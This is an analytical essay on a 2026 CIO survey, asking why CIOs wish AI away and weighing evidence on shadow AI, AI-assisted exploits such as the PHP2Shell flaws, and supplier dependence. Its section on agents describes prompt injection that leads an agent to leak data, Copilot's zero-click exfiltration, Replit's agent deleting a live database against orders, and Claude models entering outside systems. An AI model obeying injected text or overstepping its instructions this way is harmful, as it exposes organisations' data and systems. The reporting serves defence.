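A smaller share of organisations reported incidents, but the danger may not have fallen. In the 77% figure, a company with one minor infection counts the same as a company with ten serious breaches. The figure also reflects only incidents that people noticed. If AI really has weakened detection in 35% of organisations, some of them may have missed breaches, in which case the true fall would be smaller than 11 points.

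The release's main claim is that CIOs now rank AI alongside malware and phishing, but Logicalis (2025) had reported much the same a year earlier. It listed "AI-driven attacks" among the top three threats at 34%, behind malware and ransomware at 42% and just above phishing at 33%. In the 2026 survey all three figures are lower, with AI at 28%. These figures don't show AI moving up the list, though the comparison is rough because "AI-driven attacks" covers only what attackers do, while "AI itself", the 2026 wording, might also include a company's own tools.

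Logicalis has also been inconsistent about what such percentages measure. Its 2025 press release gave 42% as the share of CIOs who counted malware and ransomware among their top concerns, but its 2025 report gave the same figure as the proportion of breaches they caused. The 28% for AI in 2026 could be similarly ambiguous. This matters because a CIO whose company has suffered an attack involving AI has a more concrete reason to wish AI away than one who only listed it as a concern.

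### Other reasons to wish AI away

The survey contains at least four other possible explanations. One is the pace of adoption, which the Irish release published by Sync NI gave as the reason. Everyone who wished AI away could have been among the 51% who called adoption too fast, but the Australian result suggests that many were not.

A lack of skills may also explain the wish. It limits the AI plans of 88% of respondents, and only 44% of respondents in Logicalis's March release said they fully grasp the risks of adopting AI. Being in charge of something one does not fully understand is uncomfortable, even if nobody attacks it. But a problem shared by 88% of respondents cannot by itself show why some wished AI away and others didn't. People who lacked skills must account for at least 31 of the 43 percentage points who often wished AI had never been invented, and at least 45 of the 57 who didn't.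 The same problem applies to the 94% who reported a shortage of cybersecurity skills in the April release.

CIOs may also resent being blamed for AI that other departments own, which Logicalis says happens. A CIO who is blamed when another department's chatbot gives a customer the wrong price could wish AI had never been invented, even though the mistake had nothing to do with security.

Some CIOs might also wish AI away because they have to defend disappointing projects to their boards. In the 2025 survey, 86% of respondents faced growing expectations to prove that AI was producing returns. Other research suggests that the doubts about AI's value in the 2026 survey are reasonable. *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI* (Gibson, 2026) reports a survey by Gartner, an American research firm, in which only 13% of CIOs said AI had brought their enterprise significant or transformational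 value. Gartner put an AI project's chance of success at one in five.

Some CIOs may have wished AI away for reasons that have little to do with running IT. In the Brazilian edition, 40% of respondents expect AI to reduce their organisation's workforce, and a CIO might dread having to make colleagues redundant. The published wording doesn't limit the wish to AI at work, so respondents may also have been thinking of AI in the news or in their children's schools.

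### The case for security as part of the cause

Security still belongs among the reasons, because about a third of respondents found that AI had made part of protecting their company harder. According to the Brazilian edition, the 34% said that AI had created new blind spots, and the 35% said that it had reduced their ability to detect attacks. The published wording does not say that AI caused the slower responses reported by the 41%. Logicalis gives no figure for respondents who found that AI had improved their detection, so AI's overall effect could be better than these numbers suggest.

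Security concerns also fit the sweeping wording of the wish better than most other explanations do. A company can slow down a rushed adoption or cancel a project with poor returns, but even if it gives up AI entirely, it will still receive phishing messages that criminals wrote with AI. Only a world without AI, which is what the statement describes, would fully remove that threat. Security concerns would also explain why many Australian respondents seem to have wished AI away without thinking that their own company was moving too fast. However, this argument relies on the exact wording of the statement, which respondents may not have read so closely in a long questionnaire.

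The explanations also overlap. A single case of shadow AI can be a security problem, a governance problem and a sign of poor training, and the CIO may have to answer for it. Two CIOs with the same experience could reasonably give different reasons for wishing AI away. Bailkoski is therefore probably right that risk is part of what respondents meant, but Logicalis has not published evidence to support his stronger claim that the wish is an admission about the "risk landscape".

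## How well founded are the security worries?

Independent evidence supports some of the security worries in the Logicalis survey much better than others. Employees send company data to chatbots their employers cannot monitor, and attackers use AI. But in breaches recorded up to late 2025, criminals still got in mostly by familiar routes, which AI makes quicker. The evidence that AI agents are a security risk comes more from demonstrations than from recorded losses. The best examples of the risk of relying too heavily on one AI supplier are failures that could have happened with any online service.

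### Three sets of independent figures

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report* (2026) comes closest to a count of actual security incidents. Verizon, an American telecoms company, gathers case records from investigators and partner organisations. According to Positive Technologies' *Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026), the report covers more than 31,000 incidents between 1 November 2024 and 31 October 2025, over 22,000 of them data breaches. It includes only cases that contributors knew about, so the sample is not random and leaves out companies that never noticed an intruder.

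IBM produces its *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2026* (2026) with the Ponemon Institute, a research firm. According to SecureWorld's *2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report* (2026), it draws on interviews about 602 breached organisations in 16 countries and 17 industries. The breaches are real, but the information about what they cost and how they happened also comes from the interviews, so it depends partly on judgement. Because every organisation in the sample had suffered a breach, IBM's report cannot show how likely one is.

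The British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), an official statistic, is based on interviews with organisations between August and December 2025, so its fieldwork ended at about the same time as Vanson Bourne's. Solicitors Journal's *Cyber security breaches affecting UK businesses* reports the main result, that 43% of businesses (about 612,000) and 28% of charities (about 57,000) had noticed a breach or attack in the previous 12 months. (The match with the 43% of CIOs who often wished AI had never been invented is a coincidence.) The business figure is far below the 77% of Logicalis's respondents who reported an incident, probably because Logicalis left out small employers, which are less attractive targets and less likely to notice an attack.

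| Report | Sample | Period | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verizon | Over 31,000 incidents, 22,000 of them breaches | November 2024 to October 2025 | Counts recorded incidents |
| IBM | 602 organisations that had a breach | March 2025 to February 2026 | Real breaches; interviewees supply causes and costs |
| DSIT | British businesses, charities and educational institutions | The 12 months before interviews in August to December 2025 | Organisations report what happened to them |

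Logicalis's survey mixes reports of events, such as incidents respondents said they had suffered, with opinions, such as the view that employees' use of AI endangers data. IBM and Verizon sell security services, so they have much the same commercial interest as Logicalis, but they publish far more about their evidence.

### Confidential data in unapproved tools

Suppose a sales manager has to summarise a client's 40-page contract and her company has not approved an AI tool for the job. She logs in to a chatbot with her personal email address and pastes in the contract.

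When an employee submits a contract to a chatbot, her browser encrypts it and sends it to the provider's servers. The company's network equipment can record that her laptop contacted the chatbot and roughly how much data it sent. It can't record the contents unless the company has installed software that inspects staff's web traffic or what they paste into a browser.

The provider then decrypts the contract so the model can process the text. The provider normally saves the conversation in her chat history, and may also keep copies in backups and in logs used to detect abuse. Depending on its terms and her settings, it may train later models on the text, and its staff may read some conversations to check for misuse.

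A copy of the client's contract is now in an account the company doesn't know about. Even if the company finds out, it can't see what else is in the account or delete anything, because the account belongs to the employee. She will still have access to the contract if she leaves for a competitor. Anyone who steals her password can read it too.

She can delete the conversation, but OpenAI may not erase it promptly. It normally erases deleted chats within 30 days, but in May 2025 an American court ordered it to keep them as possible evidence in a copyright case brought by The New York Times, and the obligation lasted until September. The order did not apply to OpenAI's enterprise customers, whose contracts set their own rules for keeping data. A company that buys approved accounts still sends the same words to the same provider, but it can agree in advance how long the provider keeps them, forbid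 training on them and see who used the service.

In its 2025 report, Verizon found that 15% of employees regularly used generative AI on company devices, and that 72% of those users had logged in with a non-company email address. Together the figures imply that about one employee in nine was using AI through an account outside the employer's control. Because they come from observed behaviour, they are better evidence than the opinions of the 57% of Logicalis's respondents who think such use endangers data.

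Few companies seem prepared for the risks. *Cyber Security Breaches Survey 2025/26* (2026), a summary of the British results for firms in Northern Ireland, reports that only 24% of businesses had security measures to manage them. That figure apparently covers only businesses that use AI.

There is much less evidence of how much harm follows. In the best-known case, from 2023, Samsung engineers pasted source code into ChatGPT, and the company then banned such tools. Samsung said it was concerned that it could not retrieve or delete the data, but no competitor is known to have obtained the code. In the 2025 edition of its *Cost of a Data Breach Report*, IBM reported that one in five breached organisations had suffered a breach involving shadow AI, and that heavy use of it added $670,000 to the average cost of a breach. Baker Donelson's *Ten Takeaways from IBM's 2026 Cost of a Data Breach Report*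 (2026) lists the spread of shadow AI among the reasons for record costs in the latest edition. But companies with a lot of shadow AI may well be careless in other ways, which may explain part of the added cost.

CIOs are right that they are losing control of data, and this matters even if nobody steals it. Just sending a client's contract to an outside firm can break a confidentiality agreement. If the contract contains personal data, the company remains responsible for that data under European law. The fear that a chatbot will repeat the contract to a rival is much less likely to come true, because models rarely reproduce a document that appeared only once in their training data.

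### AI agents that can be misdirected

An AI agent needs permissions to be useful. One that handles invoices might be able to read a mailbox, look up suppliers in a database and prepare payments. If it makes a mistake, it may pay the wrong supplier before anyone notices, whereas a chatbot would give its user a bad answer.

Agents also have a weakness that ordinary software now largely avoids. A well-written program keeps commands separate from data, so a customer's name cannot become an order to delete the customer file. A language model receives instructions and data as one stream of text and cannot reliably tell them apart. If an email to the invoice agent contains an instruction to forward the supplier list to an outside address, the agent may follow it. Security specialists call this *prompt injection*. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in December 2025, in *Prompt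 injection is not SQL injection*, that developers may never be able to remove the weakness completely.

Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about AI security, wrote in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) that the danger is greatest when an agent has access to private information, reads text from strangers and can send messages out, because it can then leak data. Removing any one of these largely prevents this kind of theft. It also makes the agent less useful, since an invoice agent, for example, needs to read suppliers' emails. Companies can instead require a person to approve payments and outgoing messages, which is safer but reduces the time saved.

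By mid-2025, the Israeli company Aim Security had shown that a single email could make Microsoft's Copilot assistant send out a company's internal data without the recipient clicking on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected.

Agents can also do damage without an attacker. In July 2025 a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database for a project owned by Jason Lemkin, a software investor, although he had told it to change nothing. Replit's chief executive apologised, and the company separated test data from live data more strictly. Lemkin recovered the records. A human employee could have made the same error, but few companies would let a new recruit delete a live database without a second person's approval.

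IBM (2026) reported that, among organisations that had suffered a breach, more than 20% had experienced one targeting AI models or applications, up from 13% in its 2025 edition. This is the closest statistic on the subject, but it doesn't measure how many companies overall have had their AI attacked, and "AI models or applications" covers far more than agents.

In 2026, AI models also broke into companies that nobody meant them to attack. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models entered real outside systems during security tests, after a misconfiguration connected the models to the internet. CNN and The Indian Express reported similar cases at Meta and Google.

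This worry is the most specific to AI of the four and has the strongest technical argument behind it. Few losses had been recorded when Vanson Bourne did its interviews, partly because companies had only begun to give agents real powers. Since 60% of respondents expected their organisation to invest in agents within a year, it was reasonable to worry before many losses had occurred.

### Criminals with faster tools

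AI helps attackers with persuasion and technical work. A convincing fraudulent email used to require good command of the victim's language and some research into who reports to whom. A language model can supply both in seconds, for thousands of recipients, without the spelling mistakes that staff learned to look for. Other systems imitate a voice from a short recording, so that an employee gets a call from what sounds like the finance director. Verizon found attackers increasingly approaching people by mobile phone, including with voice calls.

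The technical worries are about software flaws. To break in through a flaw, an attacker has to find it and write a program, called an *exploit*, that takes advantage of it. AI can speed up both steps. It also helps attackers after the software's maker publishes a fix, because comparing the old code with the new shows where the flaw was. Defenders have to find every copy of the affected software, check that the fix doesn't break anything, and often restart the system. If AI shortens the attackers' work from weeks to hours while the defenders' work takes as long as before, more companies will be unprotected when they are attacked.

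Verizon (2026) reported that 31% of breaches began with attackers exploiting a software flaw. This was the first time in the report's 19 years that this method had overtaken stolen passwords as the most common way in. According to Positive Technologies, organisations had fully fixed only 26% of the flaws on an official American list of those that attackers are known to use. ThaiCERT's *Verizon DBIR Report Reveals AI Assisted Exploitation and Cyberattacks* (2026) adds that attackers can now break into systems within hours rather than months.

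ThaiCERT, Thailand's computer emergency team, also mistakenly put "AI assisted" and "31%" together in its headline. The 31% covers all breaches that began with a software flaw, whether or not the attacker used AI. Many of these attacks work because a company has left a well-known flaw unpatched for months, and criminals were exploiting such flaws long before language models. AI may have contributed to the rise, but slow patching could explain much of it.

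IBM counted one in four malicious breaches as AI-enabled, up 56% on the year before, which implies a rise from about 16% to 25%. Most of these involved deepfakes (faked voices or videos of real people) or malware made with AI. Victims can often recognise a deepfake afterwards, but they can rarely tell whether AI wrote a piece of malware or a well-phrased email. The 25% may therefore miss some uses of AI and include some guesses, and greater awareness of AI might account for part of the increase.

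IBM's cost figures also need care, because it uses the same number for two different things. Its press release gives $6 million as the average cost of an AI-enabled breach, about $1 million above the average for all breaches. The report's web page gives $6 million as the cost of a "model inversion" attack, in which someone reconstructs a model's training data from its answers. Both figures could be correct, but it would be a coincidence for them to match.

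The British survey shows no wave of AI-driven attacks. ITPro's *'Depressingly familiar'* reports that phishing was about as common as the year before, while impersonation had fallen from 17% in 2023 to 12%, and ransomware from 3% to 1%. These results are compatible with IBM's. Like Logicalis's 77%, the British figures count each business once, however many attacks it had and however convincing they were, so the survey wouldn't show whether phishing emails had improved. AI could also play a part in more of the serious breaches while the total number stays level.

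National Law Review's *Verizon's 2026 Data Breach Investigations Report Highlights* (2026) similarly concludes from the American data that attacks remain consistent with earlier years, with some new methods that use AI. In *Reading the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, the security blogger jcmunera (2026) writes that the report's main themes, such as ransomware and risks from suppliers, are old categories and calls AI "the catalyst". The CIOs who told Vanson Bourne that AI was helping attackers were right, but the evidence does not show that AI had already become the main cause of breaches. Verizon cautions, however, that its data predate the latest models.

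### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Ten months after the interviews, an emergency involving PHP, a programming language that runs on the servers behind an estimated 70% of websites, tested the worry about software flaws. On 21 October 2026, PHP's developers released urgent fixes for two flaws, together nicknamed PHP2Shell, that could let a stranger run programs on a server without a password.

Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August* that an outside audit had already pointed to one of the flaws in 2024. PHP's security team could not agree on a fix, because each option risked breaking other software or slowing it down, and nobody knew how to turn the flaw into an attack. Work on it stalled and restarted for months.

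In August 2026 researchers at Calif, a security firm, showed that flaws in PHP made an attack possible. According to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026), they were auditing PHP's source code with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model, and OpenAI paid for the audit. Google's Wiz team found the flaws independently some weeks later, using models from both Google and OpenAI. PHP's developers made the repair their top priority from 11 August, the day Calif reported the problem.

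Accounts differ on how much credit AI deserves. *PHP2Shell alarm a major cyber security wake-up call* (Tredger, 2026) quotes Joe Tidy, the BBC's cyber correspondent, as saying that the researchers had been right in 2024 but not skilled enough to work out an attack without AI. Calif wrote that knowing PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and that it had used only generally available models and no special tools. The need for human expertise is reassuring, but criminals with the same expertise could have used the same models.

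The researchers and developers planned to keep the flaws secret until everyone could install the fix. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community found the PHP flaws but stumbled*, explains that they were especially anxious to do so because current models can produce an exploit so quickly once a flaw is known. The plan failed in the last two days. Rumours appeared on social media, and Calif published a video of its attack by mistake. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* identifies another accidental leak. The PHP Foundation, which supports the language's development, also accused the software company Chainguard of distributing the fix early, which would have allowed attackers to study it. None of these failures involved AI. Someone may have known about the flaws even sooner. *PHP2Shell* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Amazon as saying it discovered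 an attempted attack on one of its decoy servers on 17 October, four days before the announcement.

With the details circulating and no fix available, the European Union's and Britain's cyber agencies advised organisations to take systems offline. Hundreds of sites went down, including government sites in the Netherlands and Finland, and Japanese banks and airlines suspended services. TechRadar's *PHP security crisis* lists Wikipedia and the Internet Archive among the major sites affected. Popular AI (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, points out that the downtime was a precaution and did not mean that anyone had hacked these sites.

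Cloudflare, which carries traffic for a large share of the web, saw thousands of attempts to use the flaws in the ten hours before the announcement, tens of thousands in the 45 minutes after it, and millions by the next day. But Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell ‘more complicated than expected to exploit’, BSI says*, reported that German, Dutch and Japanese officials had not seen any attempt succeed. The vice-president of Germany's cyber agency said the agency had expected attackers to progress much faster.

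Some early numbers were easy to misread. Tredger reports that the security company Check Point found the flaws had "affected" 10% of organisations worldwide. Officials were finding no successful attacks at the time, so Check Point was presumably counting organisations that someone had tried to attack.

By 26 October researchers had confirmed that the attack could work. SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* describes 35 successful break-ins on decoy servers that a researcher at the AI company Perplexity had set up to be easy to attack. There were still no known public reports of a break-in at a real organisation, and no mass exploitation. The security company Palo Alto Networks had withdrawn its statement linking an attack on a European government agency to the flaws.

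The first report of real victims came two days later. In *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, Corvin (2026) wrote that hackers linked to China had compromised 24 firewalls in four countries. The security firm Dream, which uncovered the campaign, counted 25 servers and thought the attackers had used AI. The campaign is serious for the organisations affected, but it was targeted and tiny compared with the millions of servers running PHP.

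The damage was limited partly because the attack is harder to carry out on a busy site. According to an explanation that Tsai passes on, it depends on reaching the same "slot" on a server more than once, and other visitors' requests keep changing the order. The shutdowns and quick repairs must have helped too, though nobody can say by how much. The danger has not passed. According to SC Media UK, the security firm Trail of Bits has a working exploit that it has not released, and its chief executive says it works against standard servers under load. Greig reports that 758,000 of the 5.1 million internet addresses identified as running PHP had versions too old to receive the fix, and that Cisco's researchers thought about half of vulnerable systems might never get one.

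In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the industry had overreacted. Taking important sites offline for a day or so was sensible given what people knew on 20 October, because the flaws were serious, the details were public and there was no fix. The episode supports CIOs' worry about speed, although the result was much better than the worst forecasts. It also suggests that repair is now the hard part. PHP's developers had two years' warning of one flaw, and Sandle (2026) argues in *PHP2Shell exposes cybersecurity's new AI paradox* that finding flaws is becoming easier than fixing them. For CIOs, that means more emergencies and more overtime, even when no attacker gets in.

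### What defenders gain

The PHP case is also the best example of AI helping defenders. The flaw had been in the code for years, and criminals with AI might have secretly worked out how to use it. OpenAI presented the discovery as proof that AI can catch such flaws before criminals do. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the sequence of events supports it, apart from the unexplained attempt on 17 October. AI also helped test the repairs, according to Popular AI. OpenAI has committed $1 billion in subsidised access to its security programme for defenders with few resources.

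AI can help a company detect attacks faster. Security software at a large firm produces far more alerts than its staff can read, and most are harmless. An AI system can group related alerts, such as a login from an unusual country followed by a large download from the same account, and summarize them for an analyst. It can also disconnect an affected laptop from the network at night, when no analyst is at work.

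IBM found that organisations making extensive use of AI and automation in security spent $1.93 million less on a breach, against an overall average of $4.99 million. Fierce Network's *IBM* (2026), a reprint of the company's release, adds that one in four organisations had not adopted such tools. The figure probably overstates what AI itself saves, because companies that can afford these tools usually have more security staff and better routines. IBM also sells such tools. Still, even a much smaller saving would be worthwhile.

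Much of the protection that works against AI-assisted attacks is ordinary. Repairing a flaw quickly closes it no matter how an attacker found it, and a rule that staff must call back on a known number before changing a supplier's bank details stops a fraudster who uses a cloned voice. ITPro reports that only 25% of British businesses have a formal plan for responding to an incident. A CIO at one of the others could reduce the risk from AI considerably with basic measures like these, without buying AI tools.

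### Dependence on one AI supplier

Tredger quotes Charlotte Wilson of Check Point, who responded to the PHP emergency by asking whether "we've become too dependent" on products whose flaws expose many organisations at once. She was talking about shared digital infrastructure in general, but the question also applies to AI, because many companies rent their models from the same few suppliers.

A company usually builds its AI tools around one model. Its staff write instructions for that model, test its answers and connect it to the company's systems. Another supplier's model will respond differently to the same instructions, so switching means repeating much of this work. Meanwhile, the supplier can raise its prices, withdraw an old version or have an outage, and the customer can do little except wait. PHP's code is public, so anyone could at least inspect the flaw and apply the fix, but a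 customer cannot repair a model that runs on someone else's servers.

Each problem had occurred before Vanson Bourne's interviews. ChatGPT was unavailable or unreliable for much of 10 June 2025. In the same month, Anthropic cut off most of the direct access to its models for Windsurf, a maker of coding tools, whose chief executive complained of getting less than five days' notice. On 20 October, a fault at Amazon's cloud business disrupted thousands of websites and apps, including some AI services.

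A break-in at a supplier can be worse than an outage. In August 2025 attackers stole digital keys from Drift, an AI chat tool for sales teams, and used them to copy customer records from hundreds of companies, including security firms such as Cloudflare. The companies were exposed because they had given an outside tool standing access to their data, not because they had made a mistake in running AI themselves. Passwork, which makes password software, lists third-party risk among the dangers that grew sharply in Verizon's latest data.

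None of the three annual reports appears to measure dependence on a single AI supplier, so the evidence consists of individual cases. These cases show a real risk, though most would be much the same with a supplier of other software, such as accounting software. Companies have more control over this risk than over the risk from criminals. They can limit what a supplier's tool can read and keep a second model ready, including an open one that runs on their own servers. Keeping a second model means testing everything twice, which is expensive, so it makes sense mainly for work that cannot stop for a day.

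## How can companies want more AI while their CIOs wish it away?

At least 37% of respondents both reported a growing appetite for AI in their organisation and wished AI had never been invented. They make up at least 86% of those who wished AI away (37 out of 43). This high proportion is not very surprising, because almost all respondents reported a growing appetite, including at least 89% of those who did not wish AI away (51 out of 57).

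Both answers can be true. In the text that Sync NI carried, CIOs describe "their organisation's appetite" for AI, whereas the wish is their own. A finance director can similarly report that the company is keen to expand abroad while privately dreading it. This doesn't explain why so many organisations press on with AI when the people in charge of it would rather not have it. The reason could be competition between companies, the CIO's position inside the company, the delay before AI brings benefits, or a habit of grumbling.

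### How strong is the appetite?

The 94% is the share of organisations whose appetite for AI grew by any amount, so a company that went from no interest to one small trial counts the same as one that doubled a large budget. In the Brazilian edition, Logicalis reports that 72% plan new investment in generative AI, which produces text, images or code, within a year. So at least 22% of respondents reported a greater appetite for AI without planning new investment in the best-known kind.

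Official surveys of business give a better idea of how far AI has spread. According to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026), between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI in the six months to May 2026. The share was 37% among those with at least 250 employees, the size that Logicalis surveyed. It had reached 40.7% by October, according to later figures from the same survey charted in Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”* (2026). Large European companies use AI more. Ireland's Central Statistics Office put the share there at 57.7% for 2025, and The Next Web's *Why EU business AI adoption is rising and still not catching up* gives about 55% for the whole European Union.

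Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) reported much higher figures in *Firm Data on AI*. Working with central banks, they surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026, at almost the same time as Vanson Bourne's interviews. They found that 69% of firms used AI, including 78% of those in the United States. The Census Bureau's figure for American firms at the time was about 18%.

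Much of that gap probably comes from differences in the survey questions. The Census Bureau asks whether a business has used AI in the past two weeks. Yotzov and colleagues showed executives a list of technologies, including robotics and image processing, and counted a firm as using AI if it ticked any of them. The mix of firms also matters, because very small businesses are numerous and use AI least. In *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, the 18% rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees.

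These surveys asked companies whether they planned to use AI, not how much of it they wanted. In the spring of 2026, between 20% and 23% of American businesses expected to be using AI within six months, only about three points more than already did. Such forecasts deserve some trust. At the start of 2025, around 9% of firms planned to use AI within six months, and actual use by the end of June matched that figure (Federal Reserve, 2026). In the four-country survey, 75% of firms expect to use AI within the next three years, up from 69% now. These figures suggest steady growth in the number of users, but they don't show whether companies that already use AI want much more of it.

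Companies' appetite for AI is therefore growing, but the 94% figure is probably too high for companies in general, because Vanson Bourne interviewed people involved in digital transformation, whose employers are likely to be keener than most. The puzzle doesn't depend on the exact figure. If only 75% of the organisations had a growing appetite, at least 18% of respondents, or 42% of those who wished AI away, would still have given both answers.

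### Keeping up with rivals

Suppose two parcel companies each make a profit of $10 million a year. Either can adopt AI, which costs $2 million a year for software, staff and security. A company with AI answers customers faster and takes business worth $5 million in profit from a rival without it. If both have AI, neither wins customers from the other. The table shows one company's profit in each case.

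| | Rival does without AI | Rival adopts AI |
|---|---|---|
| Company does without AI | $10 million | $5 million |
| Company adopts AI | $13 million | $8 million |

Adopting AI leaves each company $3 million better off, whatever its rival does. Both companies therefore adopt it, and each makes $8 million instead of the $10 million it made before. Both would be richer if AI did not exist, but a company that gave it up alone would make only $5 million. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. An executive at either company could approve a bigger AI budget and still sincerely wish AI did not exist.

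The result depends on AI mainly moving customers from one company to the other. If it also saved each company $3 million in fuel and wages, both would end up with $11 million, and neither would have reason to regret it. The companies are trapped only if AI costs more than it saves them but less than the savings plus the business at stake. The example also ignores the customers, who get faster service, so the public can be better off even when AI leaves both companies worse off.

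In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024), four economists looked for traps of this kind in social media. In the summer of 2023, they asked more than 1,000 American college students how much money they would need to leave TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. A computer would then draw a random offer, and a selected student whose minimum was below it would receive the full offer for leaving. Students had reason to answer honestly, because a false minimum could only lose them money or commit them to a deal they didn't want.

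The students first answered only for themselves. Next, they imagined that the researchers had also asked the other participating students at their university to leave in return for payment. Finally, they chose between everyone, including themselves, leaving and everyone staying.

| Who leaves for four weeks | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Only the student | Wants $55 | Wants $47 |
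| The student, after the others have had a paid offer to leave | Wants $39 | Wants $37 |
| All participating students | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

In *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), the average TikTok user wanted $55 to quit alone but would have paid $24 to have everyone quit. The second amount rises to $43 when it includes students who didn't use TikTok. Among users who preferred a world without their platform, the most common reason for staying was fear of missing out, which 76% of those on Instagram and 40% of those on TikTok mentioned.

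The evidence for a trap is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Sixty per cent of TikTok users would have paid for everyone to leave, but only 46% of Instagram users would have, and the median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10 to agree to it. Only about half of the users who started the surveys were willing to take part in the deactivation study, so the averages don't describe students in general. The campus-wide shutdown never happened because the researchers did not recruit two-thirds of the students at any university, though Instagram and Maps participants had put the chance of a shutdown at about 45% on average.

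Like these students, companies lose more by staying out when everyone else is in. But social media is of little use to someone whose friends aren't on it, whereas an AI system that forecasts demand for parcels works just as well if no other company has one. Bursztyn and colleagues repeated the experiment with navigation apps, which are also useful to someone whose friends don't have them, and the average user wanted to be paid to give them up, whether alone or along with everyone else. How far the trap extends to companies therefore depends on how much of AI's value to a business comes from beating its competitors.

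Some of the same researchers have since studied AI directly. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers what they would pay for a three-month subscription to a leading AI model for their child's education. The average amount was more than 60% higher when parents imagined that 80% of other teenagers used AI than when they imagined that 20% did. Before asking this, the researchers had told a random selection of the parents about a field experiment in which students who had used AI without restrictions scored almost 20% lower on a later test without it.

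The warning made parents much more pessimistic about what AI does to children's skills, but barely changed what they would pay for it. It did raise the share who preferred a world in which no students were allowed to use AI, from 44% among parents who heard only about its benefits to 57% among those who also heard the warning. In follow-up experiments, parents did not think better of AI when many other children used it, so they were probably responding to pressure rather than taking its popularity as a sign of quality.

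This is the closest parallel to the Logicalis finding, because parents were buying more AI while wanting less of it in the world. It shows that people can do both without being confused, though not that the same thing is happening in companies. The parent who pays for AI is also the person who worries about it, but in a company the board or the sales department may want more AI while the CIO worries.

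The Logicalis survey offers some support for the competition explanation. In the Brazilian edition, 53% of respondents expect AI to disrupt existing business models within two years, which is a good reason not to fall behind, and Logicalis writes that CIOs have to move fast enough to keep pace with competitors. But its list of what drives the appetite for AI gives no figure for competition. The main driver, named by 48%, is demand for innovation, which may or may not reflect pressure from competitors. Another 37% said successful early trials had made them bolder. Those companies seem to want more AI because it works, which competition doesn't explain.

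Competition also explains why companies want more AI better than it explains why CIOs in particular wish it away. In the parcel example, the company loses money, so its chief executive has as much reason as the CIO to wish AI away.

### Answering for other people's AI

A second possibility is that AI benefits the company while making the CIO's job harder. Suppose a sales department buys an AI tool that brings in an extra $500,000 a year. The IT department has to connect it to the customer database, check what it does with personal data and deal with its mistakes, which takes $100,000 worth of staff time. The company gains $400,000 and sensibly wants more such tools. If the CIO's budget stays the same, each new tool adds to the department's work and to the number of systems that can fail.

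Several of Logicalis's results fit this account. Although 59% of respondents call themselves the final decision-maker on deploying AI, only 36% are extremely confident that they have the guidance and good practice they need to lead it. So at least 23% of respondents have the final say without that level of confidence. And 58% say that business units and central IT are not fully aligned on priorities and direction for AI. Some control also lies outside the company, as 59% say their organisation increasingly depends on a single AI supplier for critical functions.

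But the 59% who make the final decision are also the best evidence against this explanation, because someone who can refuse a deployment has a good deal of control. The explanation could still hold if CIOs decide only on official projects, while departments and employees start using other tools without asking. That seems likely in many companies, since only 37% of respondents claim full visibility of the AI in use.

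The 62% who admit compromising on AI governance are harder to interpret. Logicalis attributes the compromises to limited understanding or capability. More training would help a CIO who relaxed the rules because nobody in the company knew how to apply them, but a CIO whom the sales director overruled would benefit from a clearer division of authority. "Not fully aligned" is also a mild complaint, which covers everything from open conflict to a minor difference over next year's budget.

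The evidence that CIOs get the blame is weaker than the evidence that responsibilities are unclear. Logicalis writes that accountability for AI's consequences increasingly falls on the CIO, but the Brazilian edition doesn't report how many CIOs have had to answer for an AI failure, or whether the project was theirs. Fear of blame could make a CIO wish AI had never been invented even if the blame never comes, but in that case reassurance from the board might help more than new controls.

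Comparing countries doesn't settle the matter. The Australian results in IT Brief Australia fit the explanation, since fewer respondents there had the final say on AI or great confidence in their governance. British respondents also had less confidence than the worldwide sample, but were less likely to wish AI away.

### Paying now for returns later

New technology usually costs a company money before it makes any, because someone has to clean up the data, train the staff and run the old system alongside the new one. If AI follows this pattern, a company can reasonably want more of it while the CIO who has to deliver it has so far seen only bills and problems.

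In the Logicalis survey, 62% of respondents were not strongly confident that AI had yet produced measurable business value. Since 94% worked for an organisation that wanted more AI, at least 56% worked for such an organisation and lacked that confidence. Even so, 56% of respondents named forecasting and predictive analysis as an area where AI has a large impact, and 45% named customer experience. Better forecasts can be obvious to the people who use them but difficult to value in money.

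Yotzov and colleagues found a similar gap between present and expected returns. In their survey, 89% of executives said AI had made no difference to their firm's productivity, defined as sales per employee, over the previous three years. The average gain was 0.29%, but the same executives expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three years. For a company with $100 million in sales and an unchanged workforce, those gains would add $290,000 and $1.4 million in sales.

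These answers are more trustworthy than most figures on AI in business. The researchers or their partners confirmed the identity of American and British executives by telephone before admitting them to the panels, and did not pay them. The same panels' forecasts of their own firms' sales and employment are generally close to the results. Nobody yet knows whether they will be as accurate about the effects of AI, which has changed a great deal since they answered. Expectations also varied widely around the average, with 60% of firms expecting no effect on productivity and 12% expecting a gain of more than 5%.

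A delay in returns explains why companies want more AI better than it explains why their CIOs wish it had never been invented. It makes sense for a company to keep paying for something that should pay off later. A CIO tired of waiting for results might want a smaller programme or a more patient board, but has little reason to wish AI away if they expect it to succeed in three years. The delay better explains the wish among CIOs who doubt the returns will ever come, or who expect to lose their jobs before they see any.

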